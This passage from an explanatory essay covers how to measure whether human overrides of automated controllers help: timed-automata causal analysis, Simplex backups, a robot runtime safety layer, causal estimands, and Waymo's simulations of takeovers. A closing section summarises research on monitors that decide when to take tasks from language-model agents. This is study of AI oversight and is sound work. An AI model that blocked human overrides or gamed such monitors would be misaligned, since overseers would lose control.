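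Timed automata are simpler models that have modes and clocks but no other continuous variables, and they suit the delay d in the effect requirement. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber, 2024) uses them to find which actions and delays caused a recorded failure. In its example, two components must never be in a critical state at the same time, and each has to stay there for exactly 3 time units once it enters. The first entered at time 1 and the second at time 2, so they overlapped. If the second had waited until after time 4, with everything else unchanged, they would not have overlapped. Its delay of 2 was therefore a cause of the failure.

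Infinitely many other delays were possible, so the method can't try them one by one. Instead, it builds an automaton that follows the recorded run but leaves the suspected delays and actions free, and searches all its runs for one without the failure.

Suppose the driver presses the button 2 seconds after the car starts to drift, the electronics take 0.5 seconds to respond, and the car leaves its lane after 2.4 seconds. The car would have stayed in its lane if she had pressed the button before 1.9 seconds, or if the electronics had responded in less than 0.4 seconds. Both delays are causes of the lane departure by this test. The analysis doesn't determine which of them should have been shorter, so engineers still have to choose a value for d.

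In their basic test, Finkbeiner and colleagues also require each component to obey its own rules in the alternative runs. No component leaves the critical state after 2 units in any of these runs, whereas a do-operation could set that delay to 2. An analyst who uses this test therefore can't blame a driver for failing to perform an override that the car didn't permit.

### Backup controllers and runtime layers

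Some systems have an automatic bypass. In the Simplex architecture, a verified controller can take over from one that performs better but is less thoroughly verified. The switch equation still applies, with a monitor setting h and the backup controller supplying m. The lane-keeping requirement is easier to prove for such a system because the backup follows a known rule, whereas the driver's response can only be estimated.

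The monitor can still fail to switch. Suppose it switches when the reading is more than 1 metre from the centre, and the sensor it shares with the controller sticks at −0.8. The controller then requests +0.4 at every step, and the monitor never switches. A car that starts in the centre leaves its lane on the sixth step. The controller didn't block the takeover, so the no-blocking requirement holds if it covers only the controller's outputs. The monitor needs a separate sensor to prevent this failure.

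*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites Simplex as a forerunner and proposes a broader runtime layer for robots. The layer sits between the software agent that plans the robot's actions and the components that carry them out. It checks each action before it starts, monitors it while it runs, and can interrupt it, roll it back or let a human override it. The rules depend on where the robot is working, so an action it may perform freely in a simulation might need a person's approval when people are nearby. In Baum and Laux's terms, the person is then a gate for some actions and a switch for others.

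In 1,000 randomized simulated trials, the layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorized actions. When conditions drifted during execution, it reduced unsafe continuation by the robot from 100% to 22.2% of cases, and 90.7% of recoveries succeeded. Qin and colleagues compared the layer with five alternatives. Those that also checked actions in advance were equally good at that check, but only the new layer detected problems during execution, at a rate of 61.3%.

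Checking actions in advance resembles the requirement over inputs, since both concern what the controller commands. The monitoring results are closer to lane keeping, because they concern what happens after an action has begun. None of these figures measures whether a human override takes effect, how long it takes or whether the agent could block it. In the 22.2% of cases where the robot continued unsafely, a person would have had to notice the problem and use the override.

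## Measuring what an override did

An override can work as specified and still leave the car worse off than the controller would have. To tell whether it did, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the override, and a log contains only what happened. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a study of Tesla users, one driver says of a takeover at a turn: "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened."

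### Three quantities

Let Y be 1 if a drive ends in a collision and 0 if it doesn't, and let h be 1 if the driver takes over at some point. Write Y₁ for the outcome the drive would have with a takeover and Y₀ for its outcome without one. People who ask whether overriding works may have any of these in mind:

- The average effect of overriding, E[Y | do(h = 1)] − E[Y | do(h = 0)], compares a fleet whose drivers always take over with one whose drivers never do.
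- The effect in the overridden drives, E[Y₁ − Y₀ | h = 1], concerns only the drives in which the driver chose to take over.
- The value of a rule for when to override, E[Y | do(h := g(z))], is the collision risk if takeovers follow a rule g that depends on recorded facts z, such as an obstacle warning.

The average effect is purely interventional. Each of its terms describes one forced setting of h, so an experimenter could measure both terms by assigning takeovers at random. The same is true of the rule, which is a conditional intervention.

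The effect in the overridden drives is counterfactual because it depends on how a drive would have gone without a takeover, given that the driver did take over. No single setting of h produces both the takeover and the drive without it. *Effects of Treatment on the Treated* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2009) describes such a quantity as involving two worlds that share a history up to the intervention. A rule that depends on what the driver was about to do, such as "ignore her if she grabs the wheel on an empty road", also needs counterfactual reasoning.

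The effect to measure depends on the decision. *Chapter 3 Causal Effects*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, gives the example of making a car safety measure compulsory, where the relevant effect is the one on people who currently choose not to use it. A developer who wants to remove the steering wheel instead needs the effect of overriding in the drives that people now override, because only those drives would change.

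### Ten thousand drives

Suppose a company has logs of 10,000 drives, of which 1,000 were hazardous. (The numbers are invented.) Drivers took over in 800 of the hazardous drives and 450 of the 9,000 safe ones. In a hazardous drive, the collision risk is 10% with a takeover and 30% without. In a safe drive, it is 1% either way.

| | Drives | Risk | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard, takeover | 800 | 10% | 80 |
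| Hazard, no takeover | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Safe, takeover | 450 | 1% | 4.5 |
| Safe, no takeover | 8,550 | 1% | 85.5 |

The drives with a takeover have 84.5 collisions in 1,250, or 6.8%. The others have 145.5 in 8,750, or 1.7%. Taking over does not raise the risk of any drive in this example. The rates differ because 64% of the drives with a takeover were hazardous, compared with 2% of the rest. An analyst who compares the two rates will wrongly conclude that taking over makes a collision four times as likely.

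If drivers took over in every drive, there would be 100 collisions in the hazards and 90 in the safe drives, a risk of 1.9%. If they never took over, there would be 300 and 90, a risk of 3.9%. Overriding therefore lowers the risk by 2 percentage points on average. The effect is much larger in the 1,250 drives that people actually overrode. Without the takeovers, these would have had 240 collisions in the hazards and 4.5 in the safe drives, a risk of 19.6% instead of 6.8%. In the drives nobody overrode, a takeover would have lowered the risk by only half a percentage point.

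The overall risk is 2.3% if drivers decide for themselves when to take over. It is 1.9% under a rule that triggers a takeover in every hazard and in no safe drive. That risk is no lower than with overriding everywhere, but the rule requires 1,000 takeovers instead of 10,000. These figures all assume that a driver who has to take over steers as well as one who chose to.

### Adjusting for the hazard

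If the log records which drives were hazardous, the analyst can recover the correct figures without an experiment. She compares drives with and without a takeover separately for hazardous and safe conditions, then averages the results using the share of each condition in the whole fleet:

P(Y = 1 | do(h)) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | h, z) · P(z)

For h = 1 this is 10% · 0.1 + 1% · 0.9 = 1.9%, and for h = 0 it is 30% · 0.1 + 1% · 0.9 = 3.9%. To get the risk that the overridden drives would have had without a takeover, Shpitser and Pearl prove that she only has to change the weights, from the shares in the fleet to the shares among overridden drives:

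P(Y₀ = 1 | h = 1) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | h = 0, z) · P(z | h = 1)

This gives 30% · 0.64 + 1% · 0.36 = 19.6%. So a counterfactual quantity can sometimes come from ordinary logs.

The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) calls this kind of averaging standardization, whose assumptions include exchangeability and positivity. Exchangeability means that, among drives with the same recorded conditions, those with a takeover would have gone like those without one if nobody had taken over. A recorded override also matches an intervention when exchangeability holds. Positivity means that every set of recorded conditions includes some drives with a takeover and some without.

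Exchangeability fails if the log doesn't record the hazard, and recording most hazards may not be enough. Suppose the car's sensors flag half of the hazards, regardless of what the driver does. Some of the unflagged drives still involve hazards, and drivers take over mostly in those. The adjusted risks are 5.5% for always overriding and 2.8% for never overriding, so overriding still looks harmful. If the sensors flag nine hazards in ten, the adjusted risks are 3.0% and 3.7%. Overriding now correctly looks beneficial, but the estimated benefit is less than a third of the true one.

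Positivity fails if drivers take over in all 1,000 hazards. The log then contains no hazard that the controller handled alone, so the controller's risk in hazards could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the overall risk of never overriding could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. More drives of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range. A statistical model could still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from safe drives to hazardous ones.

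The two problems can occur together. If reviewers label a drive hazardous only after investigating a takeover, every hazard in the log has a takeover, and the 200 hazards that drivers missed are counted as safe.

### Simulating the drive without the takeover

Developers of self-driving cars have tried to fill in the missing outcome by simulation. The most detailed public count is from Waymo, whose test cars carried trained operators who could take over at any time. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, simulated what would have happened if the operators hadn't taken over:

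1. They gave the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and let it drive on for a few seconds. They used the software version that had been running at the time.
2. They checked whether the simulated car's path overlapped with the recorded path of any other road user.
3. If it did, they replaced the other road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve to avoid a collision, and checked again for contact.

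The data cover 6.1 million miles with operators in the Phoenix area in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. The cars had 20 actual contacts with other road users or objects. Another 27 contacts occurred only in simulations of what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. In two of the actual contacts, the operator had taken over before the contact, and the simulated outcome without the takeover was somewhat worse. Schwall and colleagues counted these two by their simulated outcome, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. In five of the simulated contacts, they expected an airbag to deploy in at least one vehicle. They did not expect severe or life-threatening injuries in any of the 47.

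More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The count includes every time the automated mode ended, and only a tiny fraction of these had to do with safety, so the figure doesn't mean that operators were wrong 99.9% of the time.

The simulations estimate Y₀ for the drives in which operators took over, so they help measure the effect of the override in those drives. The estimate depends on assumptions about how other people would have behaved. In the one simulated head-on collision, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane at night. The simulated Waymo car stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. This result follows from the assumption by Schwall and colleagues that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, since a more alert driver might have swerved.

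The behaviour model can also only remove contacts from the list, never add them, because the method applies it only where step 2 finds an overlap. If a following driver, startled by the software's braking, would have swerved into another lane, the simulation misses any resulting contact. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some takeovers without simulated contact might have ended in collisions, for instance if the other driver had been distracted. Their model gives one response to each situation, and they suggest improving it by assigning probabilities to a range of possible responses.

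*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) keeps everyone else's behaviour fixed but predicts only about a second past the change in the car's action. The assumption is fairly safe over that period because drivers take about a second to react. We can't use this method to determine whether the car would have crashed five seconds later.

Researchers can also simulate an override where none occurred. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) reruns simulated failures with modified planners, starting each rerun one minimum reaction time before the failure. If no modified planner avoids a failure, the paper treats that failure as irrelevant to the planner's design. A takeover at the restart point would presumably have failed too, although an earlier one might have worked.

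Driverless cars make part of this simulation unnecessary because they provide direct evidence of what happens under do(h = 0), at least for takeovers from the driver's seat. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis had driven over 220 million miles through March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. But that figure compares the controller with people who drive the whole way. Measuring what takeovers add would require data from the same software on the same roads with an operator on board.

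### Perturbing inputs and replacing outputs

Most tests of a learned controller take less effort than a full simulation, but they fall short of measuring an override in different ways. One kind perturbs the inputs. For example, an engineer feeds a lane-keeping controller readings of 2, 3 and 4 metres, and it requests steering of −1, −1.5 and −2 metres. This measures the controller's response, which is −0.5 metres of steering per metre of reading. It doesn't measure the effect of steering on the car, since the result would be the same with the steering disconnected.

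Another kind of override replaces the controller's output. The engineer forces the executed action to −2, and the car moves 2 metres to the left. This measures how the world responds to the action, and the result would be the same with any controller.

A driver who forces −2 from position 2 leaves the car only 1 metre further left than it would have been, because the controller would have requested −1 anyway. Neither test measures this effect of the override by itself, so the engineer needs both to calculate it.

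Playing recorded sensor data back through the software is a test of the first kind. The recording doesn't change when the software steers differently, so the test reveals what the controller would have requested but not where the car would have gone. Applied Intuition's *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* makes this point about takeovers: such a replay can't determine whether a takeover was necessary, whereas a re-simulation lets the car respond. (The company sells simulation tools.)

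Input tests can also use readings that no road would produce, so a failure may never matter in practice. Output tests that stop at the first step can miss how a controller reacts to being overridden, such as by swerving back afterwards. Neither kind of test shows whether drivers take over at the right moments, which accounted for most of the difference in the 10,000 drives.

### What the driver's intention reveals

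An unrecorded hazard spoils the adjustment because the driver can see it and respond to it. But this also makes her behaviour evidence of a hazard. In the 10,000 drives, a controller that can't detect hazards should put the chance of one at 10%, and raise it to 64% if it detects the driver reaching for the wheel.

*Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) shows that such information can be useful even from a person who makes bad decisions. In its invented example, a physician decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The right choice depends on the patient's steroid level, mood and wealth. An automated agent knows exactly how the treatment works but, for privacy reasons, sees only the steroid level.

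When the steroid level is low, the patient's chance of being healthy after the visit is:

| Treatment | Chance of being healthy |
|---|---|
| Whatever the physician intends | 25% |
| Always the drug, or never the drug | 55% |
| The opposite of what the physician intends | 85% |

The agent can't do better than 55% by itself, because the drug helps half of these patients and harms the other half, depending on their mood and wealth. The physician reacts to mood and wealth, but in the wrong direction, so the agent can infer from her intended action whether the drug will help or harm the patient.

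In symbols, E[Y | do(x)] is 0.55 for both treatments. The agent that listens instead uses E[Yₓ | x′], the expected outcome of treatment x for patients to whom the physician was about to give x′. The effect in the overridden drives has the same form.

Over many visits, with later rewards counting slightly less, the physician's own policy earned a total reward of 4,649, and random treatment earned 12,147. The best policy that ignored her earned 12,162, hardly more than random, while the best policy that took her intention into account earned 19,650. When Zhang and Bareinboim made her advice available only 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, the rewards were about 13,000, 15,600 and 18,700.

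An agent that sees the person's intended action can provably never do worse than one that doesn't, since it can always ignore that action. If the person reacts only to things the agent also sees, knowing the intended action adds nothing. In the lane-keeping example, a driver who can see trees bending in the wind when the car can't may be worth monitoring even if she steers badly.

The theorem takes the person's behaviour as given, but that behaviour may change. A physician who noticed that the system always did the opposite of what she told it would probably tell it something else. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) also points out that a person who can't enforce her choice has little incentive to state it or even think about it. A driver whose takeovers only counted as advice might stop watching the road. The information in her intention may therefore depend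 on her override still working.

### Randomising overrides

A randomised experiment avoids the need to record hazards. If a coin flip decides whether the driver takes over, hazardous drives are equally common in both groups, and the company would measure 1.9% and 3.9% directly.

It could then also work out the risk that the overridden drives would have had. Shpitser and Pearl note that for an action with only two options, an experiment and a log together are enough. The 3.9% risk of never overriding is an average over the 12.5% of drives in which drivers normally take over and the 87.5% in which they don't. The log gives the risk in the second group, 1.66%. If q is the risk without a takeover in the first,

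3.9% = 0.125 · q + 0.875 · 1.66%,

so q is 19.6%, without anyone having recorded a hazard. This works only if the drives in the experiment resemble those in the log. It also treats "take over and steer as you see fit" as one action. If drivers choose between many steering commands, the equation has too many unknowns.

A more direct design records what the driver was about to do, then randomises the action taken. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this counterfactual randomization. In *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (2022), a driver, Doc, turns the wheel left or right, and a computer, Rob, senses his choice and sometimes reverses it. For the drives in which Doc wanted to go left, the effect of going right instead is the difference in outcomes between those Rob reversed and those Rob didn't. This works only if Rob senses Doc's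 choice accurately and the road doesn't change while Rob acts. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes the general idea as changing the value that some mechanisms receive while others still receive the original. In the car, the steering would receive the randomised command, while the log would record the driver's.

Suppose the company blocks one in ten of the 1,250 attempted takeovers. The expected number of collisions in those 125 drives would rise from about 8 to about 24, and the experiment would still estimate the 19.6% risk only to within about 7 percentage points either way. Blocking would also violate the requirement that nothing in the car prevent a takeover. Drivers who knew about it would probably grab the wheel earlier, which would change the behaviour the experiment was meant to measure.

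Forcing extra takeovers seems safer if a takeover does no harm in a safe drive, as the example assumes. Forcing them in one in ten of the 8,750 drives that nobody overrode would then prevent about 4 collisions, all in hazards that drivers had missed. But if being handed the wheel unexpectedly raised the risk in safe drives from 1% to 2%, the experiment would cause about 9 collisions while preventing 4. It also would not show what the controller does in the drives that people normally override.

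Collisions are much rarer on real roads than in this example, so real trials would need far more driving. Schwall and colleagues say that even 6.1 million miles are too few to draw conclusions about how often severe collisions occur. Engineers can randomise in a simulator or on a test track, or restrict the trial to low-stakes choices such as when to warn the driver, but the results may not carry over to emergencies on the road.

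### Training a monitor on the effect of intervening

Researchers can sometimes rewind a software agent's environment, which lets them safely observe the outcomes with and without an override from the same starting point. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Calibration Is Not Control* to study automatic monitors that decide when to take a task away from a language-model agent.

Many such monitors intervene when the predicted risk of failure crosses a threshold, regardless of whether intervening would help. Suppose the controller has a 30% risk of a collision in each of two road hazards. In one, a takeover lowers the risk to 10%. In the other, the car is on ice and nobody can steer it, so a takeover leaves the risk at 30%. A monitor that estimates the controller's risk perfectly gives both hazards the same score, so no threshold can trigger a takeover in only the first.

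Zhang and colleagues mainly used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent does chores through text commands. The agents were two small language models. At chosen points in a task, the researchers replayed the episode and tried three actions from the same state: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert planner, and quitting. Success scored 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, with 0.05 deducted for a handoff and 0.01 for each step. The researchers trained the monitors on these branches. During testing, the monitors had to choose one action based only on the episode so far.

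The main comparison changed only what the monitor learned to predict, using the same input features, learning algorithm and method of choosing thresholds. Regret is the average utility lost compared with the best of the three actions.

| What the monitor predicts | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Utility of a handoff minus utility of continuing | 0.152 |
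| Whether a handoff succeeds | 0.124 |
| Utility of a handoff | 0.094 |

These are averages over 26 runs with 84 test tasks. Using the difference in utility did slightly worse than using the utility of a handoff alone, because a difference of zero may mean that both actions succeed or that both fail, so it doesn't show when to quit. A monitor that predicted the two utilities separately, and used a different decision rule, had the lowest regret, 0.069.

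Among states with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was the best action in 46% and quitting in 48%. Calibrating the scores doesn't help choose between the two. When Zhang and colleagues corrected the agents' confidence scores to match actual success rates, the calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318, because the correction did not change how the states ranked.

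The planner in these tests was an idealised expert. In a live test on 300 new tasks, the monitor could instead hand over to GPT-5.4, a stronger language model. A monitor trained on intervention outcomes handed over in 35% of episodes, and the agents succeeded in 45%. The failure-based monitor handed over in 48% of episodes, and the agents succeeded in 37%. Handing over in every episode gave a success rate of 40%.

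However, the better monitor's average utility was only 0.020, while quitting at the first opportunity would have scored −0.010. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement came from better handoffs and how much from stopping at the right time. A car in traffic usually has no comparable option to quit without penalty.

The benefit also depends on whether the intervention is a good one. The new approach reduced regret by 0.076 in ScienceWorld, another simulated environment, compared with 0.396 in the equivalent test in ALFWorld. On a set of maths problems, where the intervention was to have the same model check its answer, the reduction was 0.029. On a question-answering test it was 0.019, too small to distinguish from zero.

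Trying both options, letting the agent continue and handing off control, takes about twice as long as only letting it continue. In a separate test with four possible actions, running only the quarter of the extra branches where the monitor's predictions were most uncertain gave 92% of the improvement from running all of them.

In all these experiments, software carried out the intervention, and researchers can restart software from the same state as often as they like. A person who has already seen how a drive ends can't take it over again as if for the first time. Researchers could put different drivers into copies of the same simulated drive, but they would learn how takeovers go on average, not what one driver's takeover did.
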